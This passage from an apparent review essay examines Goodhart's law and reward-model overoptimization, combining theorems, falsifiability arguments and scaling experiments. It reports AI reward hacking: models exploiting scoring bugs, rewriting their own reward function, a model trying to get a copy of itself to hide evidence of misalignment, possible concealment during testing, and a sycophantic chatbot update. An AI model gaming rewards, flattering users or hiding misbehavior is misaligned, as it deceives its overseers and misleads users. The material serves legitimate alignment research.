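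Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied the idea to chatbot training. Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep the model near its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not guarantee a good result when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. A policy could behave just like the original except that one answer in 1,000 scores 50,000 by mistake. Its average score rises by 50, the penalty is small, and the other 999 answers are no better. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for optimization that ends with a policy no more useful than the original. They also prove that if error is independent of true quality and its tail falls off faster than an exponential, simply selecting answers that score above a threshold raises true quality without limit as the threshold goes up, provided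 quality has no ceiling.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, one of them on 30,000 random strings of text, and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result. Light tails should mean no overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues had found plenty. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In their small example, the error is sizeable for outputs of middling quality and zero for very good or very bad ones. The error averages zero and has a light tail at every level of quality, but extreme scores come almost entirely from middling outputs, so harder selection can't make quality rise indefinitely.

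Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, took up dependence directly. Suppose the goal G and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and someone keeps only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds m. For large m,

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\;\approx\;\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The noisy proxy has a = b = 1 and c = 0, which gives the fraction of one half in the table of draws. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error does (a > b). Then a + c is always positive, and more selection always helps. They call this case benign because the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the proxy fades among the top scorers. Without this assumption, more selection can lower the goal even when the tails are light. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point on the proxy lowers the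 goal by a quarter of a point.

A heavier tail is not always worse. In a case where large errors occur mainly when the goal is low, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a worse case, in which the goal can fall without limit even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, provided the worst outcomes have the heaviest error tails.

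A recommendation system might produce this kind of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever they have already seen, and tested it with a measure that underestimated the attachment but had a correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction. Of 100,000 candidate settings, the one with the highest measured score got 61,099 on the measure and 986 on real satisfaction. The best setting would have got 56,539 on real satisfaction. The harm in this toy model came from an ordinary modelling mistake, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the result as compelling evidence about real platforms.

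### When the proxy leaves something out

So far the proxy has been an imprecise measure of the whole goal, but Russell's worry about unconstrained variables concerned a proxy that omits parts of the goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a robot acting for a person who cares about several features of the world, all of which draw on limited resources. The robot's objective includes only some of these features. They prove that if the robot settles in some final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to improve a feature in its objective.

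They point out that a final state like this need not be bad. If an omitted feature can't fall far, or hardly matters, the person may still be better off. But they prove that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level when two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns usually ensure. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough.

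Their example is a recommender system with four features that people value equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with each feature at 5. A system told to maximize only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, which began with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total rose at first and later fell below its starting point, whichever two features they put in the proxy.

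A reader's comment on the post *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example of when optimizing a proxy harms the goal. Suppose you value x + 2y but know only about x, and x and y share a budget of 20. You start with x = 2 and y = 10, worth 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the budget and brings the value to 30. Raising x further takes from y, and at x = 20, y is zero and the value is 20, less than at the start. Raising x would always help if the budget were unlimited or if y were worth less than x. If the budget had been fully spent at the start, raising x would have done harm immediately.

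The post itself argues that the pessimistic conclusion needs an assumption about what people want. A factory might count straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. A powerful optimizer would then make many pieces and few nails. But someone could, in principle, value twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and would be pleased with this result. If we thought the proxy equally likely to err in either direction, maximizing it would still be the best policy. We expect harm from maximizing it because we know that people want nails.

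Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also assumes that nobody intervenes. They show that the robot does good if it can keep the omitted features constant. It also does good if a person keeps updating its objective, it wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with the updates. In this second case, strength matters if it makes the robot faster, because a robot that moves faster than people can correct it loses this protection.

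### The range of available policies

Other results concern what a system could do, whatever errors it happens to meet. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), also known as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, illustrates an unhackable proxy with a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which is worse for the owner. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the robot will never prefer an outcome that is worse for the owner. Roughly, a reward can safely omit things when together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

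Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to the robot because the robot can choose only among a few fixed plans. The result would still apply if we considered only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. Skalse and colleagues also have a more reassuring result about finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that result, and the corrected version holds for almost any such set and for every true objective. So restricting an optimizer's options can make a proxy safe, but giving the optimizer more options can make the proxy unsafe again.

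This definition is strict. A single pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order makes it hackable, so the noisy proxy is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Under it, a proxy that correlates with the goal is hackable if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the goal than some reference policy. If the reference is one random output, best-of-n never makes the noisy proxy hackable in this looser sense, but it does make the flawed proxy hackable.

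Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing an imperfect proxy goes wrong, using thousands of small artificial environments such as grids and random mazes of states. They drew two reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at varying distances from the true objective. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then dropped as they increased the optimization pressure. In the rest, the agent ended with as much true reward as at any lower pressure. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is a poor guide to the rate in real systems, but the results show that optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always end up reducing the true reward.

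Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point in a shape with flat sides, and each reward function to a direction. If the shape were the floor of a room, the true objective might be to go north, while the proxy points mostly east and a little north. Someone who follows the proxy also moves north until they reach a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. Sliding south-east along the wall still makes progress on the proxy but loses ground on the true objective. Whether this happens depends on the angle between the two directions and on where the walls are. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the loss.

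Small errors can have large effects in such settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has an example in which the proxy slightly rewards reaching a state that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. Reaching the real goal brings a much larger reward, but the agent must then go a long time without reward. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever.

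### How much of the comparative claim follows

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if one optimizer can choose every policy another can, and some others, its worst possible gap between proxy and goal is at least as large. This is almost trivial, and the optimizer may never find the worst policy. Staying close to the starting point is not necessarily safer. In one of Wahi's calculations, the proxy greatly overrates an output that the model already produces half the time, and the true reward declines from the very start of optimization. With a different proxy on the same five outputs, best-of-n raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 before the reward falls towards 0.10. Wahi also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection at the time of use, in which the true reward can improve throughout, rise and fall, decline immediately, or decline and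 then recover.

So theory gives good reason to expect a wider gap when someone applies more optimization to a fixed proxy with independent errors. The extra optimization harms the true objective only if the errors are heavy-tailed, the errors are largest where quality is poor, or the proxy omits features that compete for the same resources. None of these conditions is unusual, but whether a particular proxy meets any of them has to be tested. The theory also gives no general rule for how much optimization is too much.

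The theory gives less support to the claim that stronger optimizers use more extreme methods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot drives neglected features to their limits, and Karwowski's agents can switch abruptly from one corner of the policy space to another. But none of the theorems measures how far a method is from what a designer would recognise as an attempt at the task. Best-of-n makes rare behavior common, but it returns only outputs that the model could already have produced.

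No theorem covers what people expect, so claims about foreseeability have no formal support. The example of the flawed proxy still suggests why stronger optimization might cause more surprise. A tester who reads 100 random outputs has a 90 percent chance of never seeing the flaw, while a user who relies on best-of-1,000 will see it most of the time. But a tester who ran best-of-1,000 would soon find it too.

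The mathematics applies least clearly to larger or more capable models. It covers them only if they can reach more policies or optimize harder, and capability might also improve the options that don't exploit the proxy. Suppose a better model produces outputs whose quality varies twice as widely, while the noisy proxy's errors stay the same. Best-of-10 then gives a proxy score of about 3.44 and a true value of about 2.75, so the gap falls from 1.09 to 0.69.

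## What would count against the claim, and who else predicted the same thing?

Much of the mathematics behind the comparative claim applies to any optimizer, including a school or a police force, and people who weren't thinking about AI noticed the same pattern decades ago. If an economist would also have predicted a widening gap, finding one is little evidence that AI risk writers understood something others had missed.

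### What older ideas already implied

Goodhart stated his law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law covers regularities that are real, not coincidental, but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, the amount of money in bank accounts might track spending for twenty years. If the central bank then starts limiting those accounts, banks have a reason to invent other places to keep money, and the relationship breaks.

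The social scientist Donald Campbell came closer to the comparative claim, because his law is a comparison. In the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. For example, if a police chief looks once a year at the share of crimes solved, officers may leave a few hopeless cases unrecorded, but if promotions depend on that share, they may persuade a burglar to confess to crimes he didn't commit. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently, and adds that some forms of it are unavoidable.

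Machine learning already had a similar prediction in overfitting. A program trained on a fixed set of examples keeps improving on them, but after a while it often gets worse on new ones because it has started to learn chance patterns in the set. The score on the training examples is the proxy, and the score on new examples is the true objective. A student in an introductory course could have guessed the rise and fall in the true objective that Gao and colleagues later measured. Students were also taught from textbooks that bigger models overfit more, which was partly wrong, since very large neural networks often do better on new examples than medium-sized ones.

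By 2013 researchers also knew about adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for ones that a model gets wrong. Changing a photograph too slightly for people to see can make an image classifier call a school bus an ostrich. The search needs no intelligence, because it only follows the classifier's score, and it succeeds more often when it runs longer and has more freedom to alter the picture. So two years before Yudkowsky's article on uncontainability, machine learning researchers had already met strange exploits that no designer would have listed.

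In all of these cases, the pressure on the measure grows while the optimizer's ability stays the same. For example, the new rule about promotions doesn't make the police officers any smarter.

### What AI risk writers added

AI risk writers predicted that exploitation would get worse as the system became more capable, even if nobody changed the measure or optimized harder for it. They expected a capable system to find plans its designers had never imagined, as adversarial searches had already done with pictures. They also expected new exploits to appear after each correction, and thought that good behavior from a weak system was little evidence that a strong one would behave well.

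Patch resistance isn't wholly new either, since accountants find another loophole when a government closes one. Yudkowsky added an argument that it is hard even to tell a system to try less hard. Suppose an agent filling a cauldron accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room meets that threshold, but so does adding four buckets and stopping, so the rule doesn't favor the flood. The choice then depends on how the agent generates its candidate plans. If one of its internal algorithms minimizes disk space, and the flood happens to be the plan that takes up least, the agent floods the room. The limit on effort therefore has to apply at every stage of the agent's reasoning.

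The idea that early good behavior is poor evidence of later behavior resembles Goodhart's law. A regularity that held for twenty years without pressure is weak evidence of what will happen once a central bank applies pressure. But the central bank knows when it began to apply pressure. On the AI risk account, the change comes when the system gains an ability, and the developers may not know when that happened.

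Yudkowsky also said his claim would be true if the problem mattered in practice for advanced agents and came back after most naive attempts to correct it. He didn't claim that nobody could ever solve it. Like Bostrom's, his argument assumes that understanding what people meant doesn't make a system act on it. It also assumes that human values are too complicated to write down in full, because if they were simple, the highest-scoring plan would be the one we wanted.

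### The case for expecting the opposite

There is a good argument that exploitation should fall as systems become more capable. A weak programming model asked to make some tests pass may write code that handles only those tests, because it can't work out the general behavior they sample. A stronger model can infer the program the user wanted. It also needs shortcuts less, since it can do more of the work honestly. Misbehavior should also be easier to train away when the model understands the rules that developers explain to it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released models, observed problems and fixed them in later versions.

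The best data for this view come from *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents. Researchers gave the agents a written specification and some visible tests, then ran hidden tests of uses that the specification implied. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the strong ones did much better on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore shrank as general capability rose, though even the strongest models still had some gap.

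This result counts against the claim that the gap grows with general capability. It is weaker evidence about cheating, because a weak programmer who honestly does his best, but whose code fails on anything new, leaves the same gap as one who copies out the expected answers. The researchers also measured capability with a single general-knowledge exam, MMLU, which they call a coarse measure.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) challenges the idea that understanding is what matters. METR, which tests new AI models, found several that exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating strategies when METR asked about them. A defender of the opposite expectation can answer that the developers hadn't yet trained the habit out, and that a model that already knows the rule needs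 less training to follow it.

The disagreement seems to depend on what training rewards. A model that understands people better will get more reward by doing what they want if graders reliably notice exploits. But if graders miss some exploits, the model can also use its knowledge of what they check to find those exploits.

### Which observations would count

The table lists what each part of the comparative claim predicts and the two further predictions about patches and early behavior. In every row, the experimenter has to say which kind of strength varies and keep the proxy the same.

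| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap widens | The gap grows with strength, and the true score eventually falls | The gap stays level or shrinks over a wide range of strengths while the proxy score still rises | A large gap at one strength, or a trend across studies with different tasks |
| Methods become more extreme | Stronger optimizers choose methods further from an honest attempt, though weaker ones could have carried them out | Stronger optimizers keep to the same loophole or go back to doing the task | The same exploit, used more often |
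| Exploits become harder to foresee | Designers' dated lists cover a smaller share of the harmful exploits as strength rises | The lists cover as large a share as before, or a larger one | One surprised designer, or a surprising solution that is also good |
| Patches fail | After a fix, a new exploit appears at greater strength | A fix made at low strength still holds at much greater strength | The fix works at the strength where designers tested it |
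| Early good behavior misleads | Systems that behave well when weak often turn harmful when strong | Behavior at low strength predicts behavior at high strength | Good behavior by weak systems alone |

The table omits the exploit rate because it can rise or fall without settling any of these questions. The rate is also hard to interpret. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that a model can't use a difficult exploit until it is capable enough, so the rate should jump when the model crosses that threshold. Even a sceptic would expect this jump. The post says it is an open question what happens to the rate as models improve beyond the threshold.

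Task difficulty causes a similar problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models on games with exploits whose use could be checked, and for most of the models the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty. A stronger model finds the same game easier, so it may cheat less for that reason alone. If researchers give stronger models harder games, the added difficulty may raise the rate.

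Experiments have also tested patches, but they rarely vary optimizer strength. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment that trained language models on a series of environments, each easier to game than the last. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in under 1 percent of cases, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training removed the behavior. This is some evidence that patches fail, though only at a single level of optimizer strength. The review rates the evidence on reward hacking as a weak positive signal, and the main uncertainty it identifies is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

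### How much a result should count

The likelihood ratio, a finding's probability under one theory divided by its probability under another, measures how much the finding should shift belief between them. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI risk theorist gives a 0.95 probability to proxy exploitation occurring at all and a sceptic gives 0.90. Observing it favors the theorist by a ratio of only 1.06, which would move someone evenly split between them to 51 percent for the theorist. Suppose also that the theorist gives 0.8 to exploitation growing with optimizer strength and the sceptic gives 0.5. Starting again from an even split, finding growth would favor the theorist by 1.6 and move that person to 62 percent, while finding no growth would give a ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and move them to 29 percent.

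The likelihood ratio depends on which rival view the theory is compared with. A believer in Goodhart's law might assign a probability of 0.75 to the gap widening with more optimization, so that finding would favor the theorist by a factor of only 1.07. The factor would be 4 if the rival expected the gap not to grow with general capability and gave growth a probability of 0.2. The experiments that best separate AI risk theory from its rivals therefore vary capability and hold everything else fixed.

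Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, says a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed that test had it been false. If model size had no effect and the gap in each of ten environments were equally likely to widen or narrow, at least one environment would show a wider gap 99.9 percent of the time, so a researcher who reports a single example hasn't tested the claim severely. At least nine of the ten would show a wider gap only about 1 percent of the time. Severity therefore depends on how researchers chose their environments and whether they would have published a null result.

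### Can the theory lose?

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is unfalsifiable. They say a theory can't be shown wrong in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers could make language models friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. By their analogy, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

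The objection is strong against any version of the comparative claim that applies only to superintelligence, but weaker against the versions in the table, which experimenters can test on existing systems. Barnett and colleagues themselves count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because current systems already do it. Evidence can also count against a vague theory. If the theory assigns a probability of 0.5 to good behavior by today's models and a rival assigns 0.9, each independent observation of good behavior multiplies the theory's odds against the rival by about 0.56.

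A remark in METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raises the same worry more sharply. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and METR found this visible misbehavior reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect worse misbehavior. It added that it could become more concerned if future models showed "much fewer undesirable propensities", because they might have learned to evade detection. Taken carelessly, this would make any trend in misbehavior count as bad news.

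But METR's reasoning is sound if we treat concealment as a separate hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of behaving well, a 70 percent chance of misbehaving openly and a 10 percent chance of hiding its misbehavior. Suppose also that testers have a 90 percent chance of seeing few violations if the model behaves well or hides its misbehavior, and a 10 percent chance if it misbehaves openly. If they do see few violations, the chance of hidden misbehavior rises from 10 to 26 percent, so METR is right to worry more about it. But the chance of good behavior rises by more, from 20 to 53 percent. Fewer violations are therefore still evidence against the comparative claim, though weaker evidence than they seem.

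METR had reason to take concealment seriously because OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reason about its test environment. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the testing group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not mention it.

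Researchers can test for concealment by planting exploits that leave a trace whether or not the model admits using them, and by checking whether it behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. They can also check whether the developer trained against the model's written reasoning, which gives a model an incentive to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this. If violations fall and these checks find nothing, a defender of the comparative claim should concede. But METR says outsiders can't settle the question without deep access to a developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

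Pan and colleagues included a similar qualification in 2022, when they predicted that reward hacking would become more pronounced "in the absence of countermeasures". If it doesn't, someone can always say that the countermeasures worked. That is again a separate hypothesis, and an experimenter can test it by running each level of strength with and without the countermeasure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, for example, telling models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Released models all have countermeasures, so trends among them test whether exploitation grows faster than the fixes reduce it. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is evidence on that question, but is only weak evidence about what would have happened without the fixes.

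The word "eventually" can protect a theory in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth objects that one condition of their proof excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces it with Actual Balance, the condition that some feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum today and that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Given this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

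In one of his examples, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, but the proxy counts only x. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, worth 4, because Actual Balance doesn't hold there.

Neth's argument applies equally to governments that maximize GDP and departments that maximize publications. He thinks AI deserves special concern because developers apply so much optimization and deploy systems so widely, which are differences of degree. His result doesn't specify how soon the true value starts to fall, so no finite run in which it keeps rising could refute the result. In a small simulated world, an experimenter can avoid this problem by optimizing the proxy to its maximum. In a larger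 one, testing the claim requires a stated amount of optimization by which the true value should have started to fall, and a separate measure of that value to check whether it has.

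## How does true reward change as one model is optimized harder against a fixed reward model?

Developers can rarely observe true quality falling as a proxy score rises, because they would have to pay people to judge new answers at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by treating the scores from a "gold" reward model as the answers' true quality. The model had 6 billion parameters and came from an earlier OpenAI project.

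They then trained proxies to imitate it. A language model answered each prompt twice, and the researchers marked the answer that the gold model scored higher as preferred, however small the difference. They used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold model. They set the initial policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1, so a gold score of 0.5 means the answers improved by half a standard deviation.

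### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence. For each output y of the optimized policy π, one takes the logarithm of how much likelier π is to produce it than the initial policy was, and then averages over the outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

For example, if the initial policy gave a certain answer one time in a hundred and the optimized policy always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Doubling a small change in the policy roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so its square root, d, behaves more like a distance.

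For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the rank of an output among everything the policy might produce, from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. The best of n draws is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to have rank u. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n outputs, which equals log n − (n−1)/n.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence | d |
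|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Going from 10 draws to 1,000 doubles d, but going from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only 30 percent.

Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas describe the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

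Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimization pulls the score back down. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero:

$$\alpha-2\beta d=0\;\Rightarrow\;d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad\quad \alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\;\Rightarrow\;\log d=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1.$$

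The peak gold score is α²/(4β) for best-of-n and β times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, all the improvement is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, after about 1,400 draws, with a gold score of 1.25. The score would still be 1.16 at 60,000 draws and would return to 0 only after about 200 billion. With values like these, best-of-n would need an impractical number of draws to do much harm. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled d.

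Because of this difference, we can't use KL divergence to judge which method optimized harder. Best-of-n only chooses among outputs of the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy that the last step produced. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n in these experiments. A policy can also drift in ways that add KL divergence without changing either score, or make one small, well-aimed change that alters its behavior a lot. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap and reached a higher peak.

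### How predictable was the decline?

The best-of-n formula passed its advance test at 60,000 draws, but Gao and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning formula less strictly. They chose that formula after seeing the whole curves, then fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest.

They had less success with the proxy score. No formula fitted it satisfactorily, and fits to the early data came out too low later on. As the gold score followed its formula, the gap between the two grew faster than the early data suggested. Both methods' proxy scores eventually rose roughly in a straight line. If we write that line as cd, the gap for best-of-n is

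$$cd-d(\alpha-\beta d)=(c-\alpha)d+\beta d^{2}.$$

The squared term makes the gap grow faster than linearly in d. This is good evidence for the part of the comparative claim about the size of the gap, when "stronger" means more optimization against a fixed proxy.

A curve of average scores can't show whether the exploits became more extreme or harder to foresee. Gao and colleagues could predict how much quality would be lost without knowing what the bad answers would look like. If anything, such a regular decline in quality counts against the idea that the harm arrives unpredictably.

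One published example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is right. With 100 draws it was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 draws it was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. With more draws, best-of-n replaced the right answer with wrong ones, but these were ordinary mistakes rather than ingenious ways of fooling the proxy. The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which shows that it is an imperfect stand-in for people.

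Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between the preferences people record and what they actually want. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in April 2025, that agreed with almost anything users told it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in trials, though expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. The company had no gold curve that could have revealed the problem, and a curve based on users' preferences might not have shown it.

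Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their results to much more capable systems. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They considered it plausible that later systems could do this, and that the trends might then break, perhaps through a sudden change of behavior. Their curves therefore describe what happens when a policy reaches a reward model's errors without looking for them, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky were mostly concerned with systems that could look for those errors on purpose.

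### What moves the peak?

A better proxy delays the decline in true reward. When Gao and colleagues held the policy and the data constant and made the reward model larger, β fell smoothly, and for reinforcement learning α hardly changed. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

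More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, where true quality follows a bell curve, the improvement in true quality is at most

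$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The optimizer has no information about the rest, so its limit is the best of those 2pM answers. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise this limit. Collecting more data does raise it, but slowly. If one answer in ten is relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 31 percent.

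To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-n's highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. With the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the data can't distinguish the two, but they do rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The theorem concerns how much the true score can rise. It doesn't imply that the score must fall afterwards, which depends on the proxy's errors.

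Developers can also collect new preferences during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. With k rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term βd log k, so true reward peaks k times as far from the initial model and the peak is k times as high. They expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

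A KL penalty helped much less in their experiments. It stopped the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, so it had the same effect as ending training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Combining several proxies worked better. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. They also ran the experiments with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled, to imitate disagreement among human judges. Neither scoring rule led to overoptimization with best-of-n, even at 12,500 draws. Averaging the scores without a penalty did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy,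 since one reward model that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average.

With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues removed it by adding a small KL penalty, with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which did hurt performance. So whether the true score falls doesn't depend only on the amount of optimization. But 12,500 draws correspond to a KL divergence of only 8.4, so the true score might peak beyond that point. Also, five reward models with the same blind spot would not disagree about it.

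A proxy with higher accuracy on a held-out test is not always safer to optimize. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal test losses were equally robust, whatever their size and data. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using as the proxy a language model that judged which of two stories was better, and a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. The test used stories written by people, while in training the judge had to rate the policy's own increasingly unusual stories.

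### Larger policies against the same proxy

Gao and colleagues found nearly equal gaps between proxy and true reward for their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results were similar whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. They suggested that a larger policy might imitate the human examples in its earlier training more accurately without putting more pressure on the reward model. These results count against the claim that stronger optimizers exploit a proxy more, if "stronger" means a larger policy, though the researchers describe their exploration as brief.

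Later experiments disagree with each other. Some developers now use methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) used three such methods to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4's judgments as the true objective. As they let the policy move further from its starting point, summary quality rose and then fell. When they allowed the most movement, quality peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

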